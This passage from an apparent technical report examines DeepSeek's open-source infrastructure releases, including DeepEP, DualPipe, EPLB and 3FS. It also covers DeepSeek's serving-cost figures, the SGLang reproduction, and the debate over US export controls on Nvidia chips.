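DeepEP reads incoming data with an unusual PTX instruction, `ld.global.nc.L1::no_allocate.L2::256B`. `ld.global` loads data from the GPU's main memory, and `.nc` sends the load through a "non-coherent" cache, which does not check whether the data in memory have changed since it stored its copy. The last two parts are hints to the hardware. `L1::no_allocate` is a hint not to keep the data in the SM's L1 cache, and `L2::256B` is a hint to fetch 256 bytes into the GPU's shared L2 cache.

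Nvidia intends `.nc` for data that stay constant while a kernel runs, but DeepEP uses it on buffers that other GPUs may be writing to at the time. Nvidia's rules leave the result undefined, since the load could return an old value.

DeepSeek says its engineers tried the read-only kind of load because the compiler could not automatically unroll loops (write out their repeated steps in full) that used the safe kind. The read-only loads were much faster, even compared with safe loads unrolled by hand, but they sometimes returned wrong data. The engineers then learned from Nvidia's documentation that the non-coherent cache and the L1 cache are one unit on Hopper. They reasoned that if the SM kept nothing in L1, it could not return an old copy. Their tests on Hopper gave correct results, but they describe the explanation as a guess. It holds only if Hopper always obeys `no_allocate`, which could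 be only a hint.

Users can turn the instruction off by setting `DISABLE_AGGRESSIVE_PTX_INSTRS=1` when building DeepEP. Engineers online compared the trick to the hunt for undocumented processor instructions in the 1980s and 1990s. One asked whether Nvidia could break DeepEP by changing the behavior on later chips, and another answered that this was why the setting existed. The trick depends on Hopper's caches, so it has the same benefits and risks on an H100.

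### DualPipe

DeepEP makes the transfers faster, but in V3's training they still took about as long as the computation. The University of Washington's *Introducing Piper* (2026), which describes a system for programming training schedules, cites this ratio as a reason engineers need fine control over what each GPU does and when. DualPipe, released on 27 February, is DeepSeek's schedule for running the transfers at the same time as the computation.

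DeepSeek trained V3 with pipeline parallelism, dividing the model's layers into 16 stages on different GPUs. It also split each batch into micro-batches, which go through the stages one after another. A forward pass produces the model's predictions, and a backward pass then goes through the stages in reverse to calculate how each weight should change. The GPUs running the later stages are idle until the first micro-batch reaches them, and some GPUs are also idle at the end. Engineers call this idle time a bubble.

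DualPipe pairs the forward pass of one micro-batch with the backward pass of another on the same GPU. It divides both into attention, dispatch, expert computation and combine, and interleaves the parts. While tokens from the forward pass travel to their experts, the GPU computes part of the backward pass, and vice versa. To keep both kinds of work available, DualPipe feeds micro-batches into the pipeline from both ends. The first and last GPUs therefore each need both the first and last stages of the model, and the pipeline as a whole stores every parameter twice.

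DeepSeek's *DualPipe* (2025) README compares the bubble with those of two older schedules, 1F1B and ZB1P. In the formulas below, *p* is the number of pipeline stages, *F* the time for a forward pass through one stage, *B* the time for a full backward pass, *W* the part of *B* spent on the weights' gradients, and *FB* the time for a forward and a backward pass that overlap. The last column is an invented example with 16 stages. A forward pass takes one unit of time for computation and one for transfers, and a backward pass takes two for computation (one of them for the weights' gradients) and one for transfers, so *F* is 2, *B* is 3 and *W* is 1. If all transfers are hidden, *FB* is also 3.

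| Schedule | Idle time | Copies of parameters | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1F1B | (*p* − 1)(*F* + *B*) | 1 | 75 |
| ZB1P | (*p* − 1)(*F* + *B* − 2*W*) | 1 | 45 |
| DualPipe | (*p*/2 − 1)(*FB* + *B* − 3*W*) | 2 | 21 |
| DualPipeV | ((*p* − 1)/2)(*FB* + *B* − 3*W*) | 1 | 22.5 |

DualPipe's advantage comes mostly from the overlap. If the transfers in the example took no time, ZB1P would be idle for 15 units and DualPipe for 14. The overlap also speeds up the rest of the step, because each forward and backward pair takes three units instead of five.

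On the day of the release, Qi, Wan and two colleagues at Sea AI Lab (2025) argued in *DualPipe could be better without the Dual* that the second copy of the parameters was unnecessary. The schedule consists of two mirrored halves, so in a pipeline of eight GPUs, the first and last hold the same stages and follow the same timetable. They removed one half and sent each micro-batch down the remaining GPUs and back up, which gives the schedule a V shape. This doubles the traffic between pipeline stages, but that traffic is small compared with the traffic to and from the experts. DeepSeek adopted the idea as DualPipeV.

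The second copy of the parameters took up little memory on DeepSeek's own GPUs, because nearly all of V3's parameters belong to experts, which DeepSeek spread over 16 stages of 64 GPUs each. Each GPU held about 0.64 billion parameters, or 1.3 GB at two bytes per parameter. A developer who spreads the experts over fewer GPUs would save more memory with DualPipeV. For training without expert parallelism, Qi and colleagues recommend separating the forward and backward passes again, which can remove the bubble completely.

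Zhao and colleagues measured how DeepSeek's training system performed on 2,048 H800s. One step took 19.9 seconds, including about 14 seconds of overlapping forward and backward passes and 2.06 seconds (10%) of idle time. The GPUs averaged 432 TFLOPS, or 43.7% of their BF16 peak, counting the whole attention matrix. V3 needs only half of that matrix, because tokens attend only to earlier ones, and counting just that half gives 38.9%. Both percentages overstate the system's efficiency somewhat, since most of V3's matrix multiplications run in FP8, where the peak is twice as high. At this speed the cluster processes 273 billion tokens a day and would take 54 days to process V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens.

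The code DeepSeek released contains only the schedule, so users have to write the function that overlaps a forward and a backward pass for their own model. To show how its own version worked, DeepSeek published recordings of GPU activity over time, viewable in a web browser. The training recording covers one forward and backward pair with four MoE layers each. DeepSeek simulated perfectly even routing and left out the traffic between pipeline stages, so the recording shows a best case.

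DualPipe mainly hides InfiniBand traffic, which an H100 cluster would also have. The slow NVLink influenced the choice of DualPipe less directly. It discouraged DeepSeek from splitting layers across several GPUs in training, so DeepSeek relied on pipeline and expert parallelism instead.

### EPLB and uneven experts

In practice, some experts receive many more tokens than others, and all the GPUs have to wait for the one with the most work. EPLB makes extra copies of the busiest experts and decides which GPU should hold each copy. Zhang (2025), in *Code Review*, describes it as a single Python file of about 160 lines that uses simple rules of thumb.

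DeepSeek's README for EPLB has an example with 12 experts, numbered 0 to 11, in four groups of three. Their loads are 90, 132, 40, 61, 104, 165, 39, 4, 73, 56, 183 and 86. Two nodes with four GPUs each have room for 16 experts, so EPLB can add four copies. Under the "hierarchical" policy it proceeds as follows:

1. It assigns whole groups to nodes as evenly as possible. The groups' loads are 262, 330, 116 and 325, and the best split is 446 on one node and 587 on the other.
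2. Within each node, it repeatedly copies the expert with the highest load per copy. The first node gets second copies of experts 5 and 4, and the other node second copies of experts 10 and 1.
3. It distributes the experts over the node's GPUs, starting with the heaviest and always choosing the least busy GPU that has room.

| GPU | Experts | Load |
|---|---|---|
| Node 0, GPU 0 | 5, 6 | 121.5 |
| Node 0, GPU 1 | 5, 7 | 86.5 |
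| Node 0, GPU 2 | 8, 4 | 125 |
| Node 0, GPU 3 | 3, 4 | 113 |
| Node 1, GPU 4 | 10, 9 | 147.5 |
| Node 1, GPU 5 | 10, 2 | 131.5 |
| Node 1, GPU 6 | 0, 1 | 156 |
| Node 1, GPU 7 | 11, 1 | 152 |

The average load per GPU is 129, and the busiest GPU has 156, or 21% more. Without copies of experts, the GPU with expert 10 would have at least 183.

The "global" policy ignores the groups and treats all the GPUs as one pool. In this example it would copy the same four experts, but the busiest GPU would have a load of only 138.5. However, it scatters groups over several nodes, which undermines node-limited routing. DeepSeek uses the hierarchical policy for prefill and the global one for decode, where the original low-latency kernels sent every token directly to its expert's GPU anyway.

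EPLB takes the expert loads as input and does not predict them. Serving systems usually give it recent statistics and rearrange the experts periodically, about every ten minutes in DeepSeek's original plan for V3, but the loads can change in between. LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026) reports that GPU loads can still be uneven with EPLB running, and adds two methods that act when tokens are dispatched. LPLB solves a small optimization problem to divide the current tokens among the copies of an expert, and Waterfill balances the work of the shared expert. Since EPLB only calculates a placement, it does not depend on Hopper or NVLink. vLLM, another serving system, offers both EPLB policies on Huawei's Ascend chips.

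### Version 2 and DeepEP's successors

DeepSeek rewrote DeepEP in 2026. According to the new *DeepEP* README, communication now uses 4 to 6 SMs instead of 24 when training a model like V3, at the same speed or better. On an H800, that frees about 14% of the chip for computing. DeepEP now also calculates how many SMs it needs, so users no longer have to find the number by experiment, as Nous Research did. On eight Blackwell GPUs in one node, dispatch reaches 643 GB/s with 24 SMs and 726 GB/s with 64.

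Version 2's buffers take up more memory, and DeepSeek dropped the low-latency mode that used no SMs during transfers. Only the old kernels, which DeepSeek keeps for compatibility, still use the undefined load instruction.

The new version runs on NCCL, Nvidia's standard library for communication between GPUs, which had recently gained functions that let a GPU start network transfers itself. Nvidia's engineers used the same functions for a library of their own. Goldman, Boker and colleagues (2026), in *NCCL EP*, adapted DeepEP's low-latency kernels and took the high-throughput ones from Hybrid-EP, an experimental branch of DeepEP. They also shrank the low-latency buffers. DeepEP sends a token once for each expert, even if two of the experts are on the same GPU, and reserves space accordingly. NCCL EP sends it once per GPU and packs the returning results without gaps. With *E* experts, *N*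 GPUs and *K* experts per token, the buffers become smaller by a factor of

2*E* ÷ (*N* + *K*).

For 512 experts, 64 GPUs and 8 experts per token, this is about 14. For V3's 256 experts it would be about 7.

In DeepEP, the GPU starts a transfer by writing directly into the network card's control registers, whose layout differs between manufacturers. Developers therefore have to adapt the code to every combination of GPU and card, and DeepSeek's version supports only Nvidia hardware. *UEP* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) solves this by returning control of the card to the CPU. The GPU still decides when to send each token, but it passes a short command to a CPU thread, which operates the card through a standard Linux library. The data still travel directly between GPUs. With 7 KB tokens on a 400-gigabit network, the CPU must handle up to seven million commands per second for each GPU, so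 UEP divides them among several threads. It also numbers its messages, because Amazon's network cards may deliver them out of order.

On Nvidia GPUs with Amazon's network cards, UEP achieved up to 2.1 times the throughput of the best existing alternative. On AMD GPUs with Broadcom network cards, Mao and colleagues report performance comparable to that of DeepEP on Nvidia hardware, and on 16 such nodes, training DeepSeek-V3 was up to 45% faster with UEP than with AMD's own software.

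## 3FS, the serving figures and the dispute over export limits

The last two code releases of Open Source Week, 3FS and smallpond, handle stored data. DeepSeek released them on 28 February 2025, and a day later it described how it served V3 and R1 and what this cost. By then, people were arguing about whether DeepSeek's efficiency showed that US export rules had failed.

### How 3FS stores data

3FS, the Fire-Flyer File System, combines the solid-state drives (SSDs) of many storage servers into one file system that all the GPU nodes share. Chugh explains in a blog post on its design that AI companies need an unusual file system because thousands of machines read training samples in random order, and the samples never change. The cluster also writes data in bursts when it saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state from which training can resume after a failure.

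3FS divides each file into chunks and spreads them over many drives, so that a large read can use many drives and network cards at once. It keeps several copies of each chunk on different servers, which form a chain. A write proceeds as follows:

1. The client sends the new data to the first server in the chain.
2. Each server stores the data as a pending version, keeps the old version, and passes the new one on.
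3. The last server makes the new version final and sends a confirmation back along the chain. Each server then discards its old version.

In ordinary chain replication, only the last server answers reads, because a write reaches it only after reaching all the others. 3FS uses a variant called CRAQ (Chain Replication with Apportioned Queries), in which any server can answer, so with three copies, three drives can share the reads. The drawbacks are that every write has to reach every copy and a read that arrives during a write may have to wait. This design suits training data, which DeepSeek writes once and reads many times.

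A separate database records where the chunks are. In DeepSeek's description of it, which Lockwood quotes, every file and folder has an ID number, and a table links each name to its ID and the parent folder's ID. Renaming a folder therefore changes a single entry, even if the folder contains millions of files.

3FS skips the file cache, where operating systems normally keep recently read data in memory in case a program needs them again. A training run reads its samples in random order from a dataset much larger than memory, so the cache would usually have discarded a sample long before its next use. Caching does not affect the order in which a program requests data. This contradicts the explanation in Tom's Hardware that 3FS skips the cache because caching could make a model link unrelated data by reading them repeatedly in the same order.

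DeepSeek also uses 3FS when serving its models. If a user continues a conversation, or many prompts begin with the same text, the system can load the KV cache for that text from SSDs and skip part of the prefill. In one 24-hour period, 342 billion input tokens came from this cache. At V3's 70 KB per token, that is about 24 petabytes, or 278 GB/s on average. MLA's compression makes storage on SSDs more practical too, because the cache would otherwise be several times as large. Zhao and colleagues report that moving the cache from the CPU's memory to the GPU can saturate the PCIe bus and slow down the experts' InfiniBand traffic, which uses the same bus.

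### The storage tests and smallpond

The README for the *Fire-Flyer File System* describes three tests, all by DeepSeek:

| Test | Hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading large blocks | 180 storage nodes, each with 16 SSDs of 14 TiB and two 200-gigabit network cards; over 500 client nodes | 6.6 TiB/s in total |
| Sorting 110.5 TiB | 25 storage nodes with two 400-gigabit cards each; 50 compute nodes with 192 cores and one 200-gigabit card each | 30 minutes 14 seconds (3.66 TiB per minute) |
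| Reading the KV cache | One 400-gigabit card per client node | Up to 40 GiB/s per client node |

The 180 storage nodes in the read test could each send at most 50 GB/s, or 9 TB/s in total. The measured 6.6 TiB/s equals 7.3 TB/s, or 81% of that maximum. According to Tom's Hardware, training jobs were reading another 1.4 TB/s at the same time, which brings the total to about 96%. The network cards were therefore the bottleneck, and faster software could have gained little.

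The sorting test was mainly a test of smallpond, DeepSeek's framework for processing large datasets. Smallpond builds on DuckDB, an open-source database that runs inside a single program without a separate server. It divides a dataset into partitions, runs DuckDB on many of them in parallel, and stores the results on 3FS. In the test, it distributed the records over 8,192 partitions by the first bits of their keys, then sorted each partition. If each phase read the whole dataset once, the compute nodes read about 134 GB/s, or 11% of their network cards' capacity. The result is therefore weak evidence of 3FS's top speed.

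Neither program has much to do with the H800. The 180 storage nodes belonged to Fire-Flyer 2, an older cluster with 10,000 A100 GPUs, and the export rule did not limit storage networks.

### Serving V3 and R1

DeepSeek serves its models with separate groups of GPUs for prefill and decode. A prefill group has four nodes and a decode group has 18. In both, EPLB adds 32 copies of busy experts to the original 256, so each GPU holds nine routed experts in prefill and two in decode.

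The large decode groups make better use of the Tensor Cores. Suppose each GPU handles 128 requests, as in DeepSeek's published recording of decoding. With 144 GPUs and eight experts per token, each copy of an expert receives

128 × 144 × 8 ÷ 288 = 512 tokens per step.

A GPU has to read an expert's weights from memory once per step, however many tokens use them. Above about 295 tokens per expert, the FP8 arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights, so with 512 tokens the multiplication is compute-bound. With only eight GPUs and no extra copies of experts, each expert would receive 32 tokens, and the Tensor Cores would be idle most of the time while weights load. Larger groups of GPUs create more traffic between nodes, but DeepSeek alternates between two batches so that one batch's communication overlaps with the other's computation.

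The number of nodes changed during the day, and DeepSeek moved some to research and training at night. *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), a translation of DeepSeek's Chinese text, gives a peak of 278 nodes and an average of 226.75 for the 24 hours from noon on 27 February, Beijing time.

DeepSeek (2025) reported an average of 73,700 input tokens per second for each prefill node and 14,800 output tokens per second for each decode node. The input figure includes tokens read from the KV cache on SSDs, which need almost no computation. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* repeats the daily totals: 608 billion input tokens, of which 342 billion came from the cache, and 168 billion output tokens. The model therefore processed 44% of the input tokens, or about 32,200 per second per prefill node. The totals also imply that about 95 nodes worked on prefill and 131 on decode,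 which matches the overall average of 226.75 nodes.

Each user received 20 to 22 tokens per second, about a third of the theoretical limit of 67 that Zhao and colleagues calculated for InfiniBand.

### The 545% margin

DeepSeek estimated its costs by assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU per hour:

226.75 nodes × 8 GPUs × 24 hours × $2 = $87,072 per day.

For the revenue, it assumed that every user paid the full price for R1. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* lists the prices, which give:

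| Tokens | Number | Price per million | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, from the cache | 342 billion | $0.14 | $47,880 |
| Input, computed | 266 billion | $0.55 | $146,300 |
| Output | 168 billion | $2.19 | $367,920 |

The sum is $562,100. DeepSeek used unrounded token counts and reported $562,027. That revenue exceeds the cost by $474,955, or 545% of the cost. Companies usually state margin as a share of revenue, which here would be 84.5%.

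DeepSeek acknowledged that it earned much less than the theoretical revenue, because V3 was cheaper than R1, the website and app were free, and users paid lower prices at night. The calculation also leaves out salaries, research and model training. But DeepSeek needed only 15.5% of the theoretical revenue to pay for the GPUs.

Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* took the figures as proof that DeepSeek's approach was commercially feasible, but that conclusion requires the actual revenue. Lee, in *Are frontier labs making 80+% gross margins on LLM inference?*, found the rental price of $2 per GPU-hour realistic, since long-term contracts for H100s cost about $1.75 to $2.50 per hour. The figures are better evidence of low costs than of profits. At that rental price and 14,800 tokens per second, a decode node produces a million tokens for $0.30.

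### The SGLang reproduction

In May 2025, the SGLang team rebuilt the serving system with DeepEP, DeepGEMM and EPLB on 96 H100s. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 52,300 input and 22,300 output tokens per second per node for prompts of 2,000 tokens. The team tested prefill on four nodes and decode on nine, each without waiting for the other. It also compared its results with DeepSeek's production figures and published recordings, at prompt lengths of about 4,000 to 5,000 tokens:

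| Tokens per second per node | DeepSeek, production | DeepSeek, recording | SGLang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, without cache hits | 32,206 | 62,713 | 50,302 |
| Decode | 14,800 | 18,598 | 17,373 |

SGLang's prefill speed rose to 59,337 when the team simulated perfectly balanced experts. For decode, the team imitated speculative decoding by adding artificial delays and assuming that 70% of drafted tokens were correct. EPLB made prefill 1.49 times as fast and decode 2.54 times as fast, but the team had given it statistics that matched the test data, which a real service can't have in advance.

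SGLang's best decode result, 22,300 tokens per second, is 50% above DeepSeek's production figure, but users would have waited longer for each token. Each GPU handled 256 requests at once, and each request received about 10 tokens per second, half the speed DeepSeek's users got.

The reproduction confirms that outsiders could combine the released parts into a fast system. It can't show how much the H800's slower NVLink reduces performance, because it ran on H100s, which have the full 900 GB/s. In decode, the difference is probably small, since DeepSeek sent all the traffic between experts over the InfiniBand cards. In prefill, GPUs forward tokens over NVLink, which gives the H100 an advantage. SGLang was still slower than DeepSeek's recording, which suggests that NVLink was not the main bottleneck, but the two systems also differed in their software. Isolating the effect of NVLink would require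 testing the same software on both chips.

### Do the releases show that export limits fail?

Some commentators concluded that good software can make up for restricted chips. Wccftech drew this conclusion the day FlashMLA came out, relying partly on the mistaken claim of an eightfold speedup. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, made a broader argument in June 2025. He credited open-source software and chip packaging (Lim, 2025, *China can shrug off U.S. tech controls*) and said there was "no need to worry" because Huawei could connect many weaker chips into clusters (Taipei Times, 2025). Ren was not discussing DeepSeek's releases, and he admitted in the same interview that Huawei's chips were a generation behind. Larger clusters also need more communication, which was already DeepSeek's bottleneck with H800s.

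DeepSeek's success with the H800 is weak evidence that chip restrictions cannot work, because DeepSeek never had to make up for slow Tensor Cores or slow memory. It is better evidence that the 2022 rule restricted the wrong feature.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a US competitor of DeepSeek, had defended the export controls in an essay a month before Open Source Week. Willison (2025) quotes him as saying that AI developers constantly find ways to make models more efficient, a trend Amodei thought DeepSeek's progress was part of. According to Kowatek's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*, he wrote that DeepSeek had come close to US models 7 to 10 months older, at a much lower cost.

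DeepSeek's release of its code strengthened the argument that companies with more and better chips stay ahead if everyone can use the same improvements. SGLang, which had adopted the code, later ran V3 and R1 on Nvidia's GB200, a Blackwell system that the US did not allow DeepSeek to buy. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports 3.8 times the H100's prefill speed per GPU and 4.8 times its decode speed. Some of the gain came from 4-bit weights. With the number formats DeepSeek uses, the results imply speedups of about 2.7 and 3.3 times. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*, serving R1 at 54 tokens per second per user costs $0.082 per million tokens on the GB200 and $0.59 on the H100.

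DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-wrote the hardware paper, which contains support for both sides. In it, Zhao and colleagues credit the joint design of software and hardware with "leveling the playing field for smaller teams". They also describe how export rules limited the size of DeepSeek's cluster. The network used to train V3 has eight separate planes, one for each GPU in a node. With 64-port switches in two layers, each plane can connect 2,048 GPUs, so the whole network could hold 16,384. DeepSeek installed just over 2,000, "due to policy and regulatory constraints".

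The engineers do not say that DeepSeek would otherwise have bought all 16,384 GPUs, but the example gives an idea of how a shortage limits training. At the speed they measured, 2,048 GPUs would take 54 days to train V3. Eight times as many, running equally efficiently, could train it in about a week or use eight times as much computation in the same 54 days. Software that made every GPU 20% faster would be equivalent to adding only about 400 GPUs to the 2,048.

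Opponents of the controls also argue that they push China to develop its own chips. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", though Nvidia benefits from sales there. The China analyst Bill Bishop disagrees in TBPN Digest's *Bill Bishop on why selling H20 chips to China is strategically naive* (2025). He points out that Xi Jinping has already ordered Chinese companies to end their dependence on Nvidia, so selling them chips would not change their plans.

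### The H20, the H200 and Blackwell

The H20, Nvidia's main chip for China after the 2023 rule, has nearly the opposite weaknesses to the H800. It has full NVLink speed and faster memory, but only about 15% of the H800's 16-bit arithmetic. It decodes quickly but is slow at training and prefill, and it gains little from techniques that save NVLink traffic. The US government banned its sale in 2025, then reversed the ban and asked for 15% of the revenue. Schneider (2025) discussed this with two chip-policy experts that August in *EMERGENCY POD*.

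The H200 is a stronger Hopper chip, with the H100's arithmetic speed and full NVLink but more memory. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the US began to consider H200 export licenses case by case in January 2026. The first chips, for ByteDance and Tencent, did not arrive until August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, adds that each company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 but had to keep most of them outside mainland China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending 25 October and announced in November that it had stopped shipping them.

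Blackwell chips still required an export license. The Commerce Department confirmed on 31 May 2026 that this requirement also applied to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). A US government panel approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

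### Chinese chips and DeepSeek's access to Blackwell

Chinese chip makers adapted some of DeepSeek's software to their own hardware. The FlashMLA README links to versions for chips from MetaX, Moore Threads, Hygon and others. These ports had to replace most of the low-level code because FlashMLA's schedule depends on Hopper's registers and matrix instructions. AMLA, the competing kernel for MLA, runs on Huawei's Ascend 910. These adaptations make better use of Chinese chips but cannot raise their peak speed. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* estimated that Nvidia's best chip was about four times as powerful as the H100, and that Huawei would not surpass its best existing chip until the end of 2027.

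DeepSeek-V4, released in April 2026, can run on Huawei chips, but DeepSeek apparently did not train it on them. In November, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, by Will DePue, presented evidence that it was trained on Blackwell chips. Training begins with random weights, which a GPU generates in a way that depends on its number of SMs, and traces of those weights survive in the finished model. DePue searched for the random seeds and chip layouts that would reproduce these traces. The smaller model, V4-Flash, matched a chip with 148 SMs, the number in Nvidia's B200 and B300, and V4-Pro matched one with 152, the number in the GB200 and GB300. V3 matched Hopper, though the method cannot distinguish an H800 from an H100.

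The evidence identifying the chips is convincing. The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and DePue reproduced the V4-Flash match on a real Blackwell chip. However, the fingerprint shows only which chips DeepSeek used to create the initial weights. DeepSeek probably trained the models on the same hardware, but the weights contain no information about where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law. DePue estimates from the size of the models and their training data that V4-Pro needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell GPUs, with a possible range of 750 to 6,000. If DeepSeek trained V4 on them, V4 is not an example of what a company can achieve with only the chips that export limits allow.

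*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power of more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. Part of the evidence is that China records server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports sending. China counts goods by where they were made, so the gap includes servers that passed through countries such as Malaysia. It also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to export, but the high average price of the servers suggests that many contained AI chips.

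Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. BIS (2026) announced a rule against using such rentals to get around the export limits. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, from 19 November, exporters need a license for advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million on the 2022 rule's scale, on which an H800 scores about 15,800. Roughly 760 H800s would reach it, a little over a third of the number in the cluster that trained V3.
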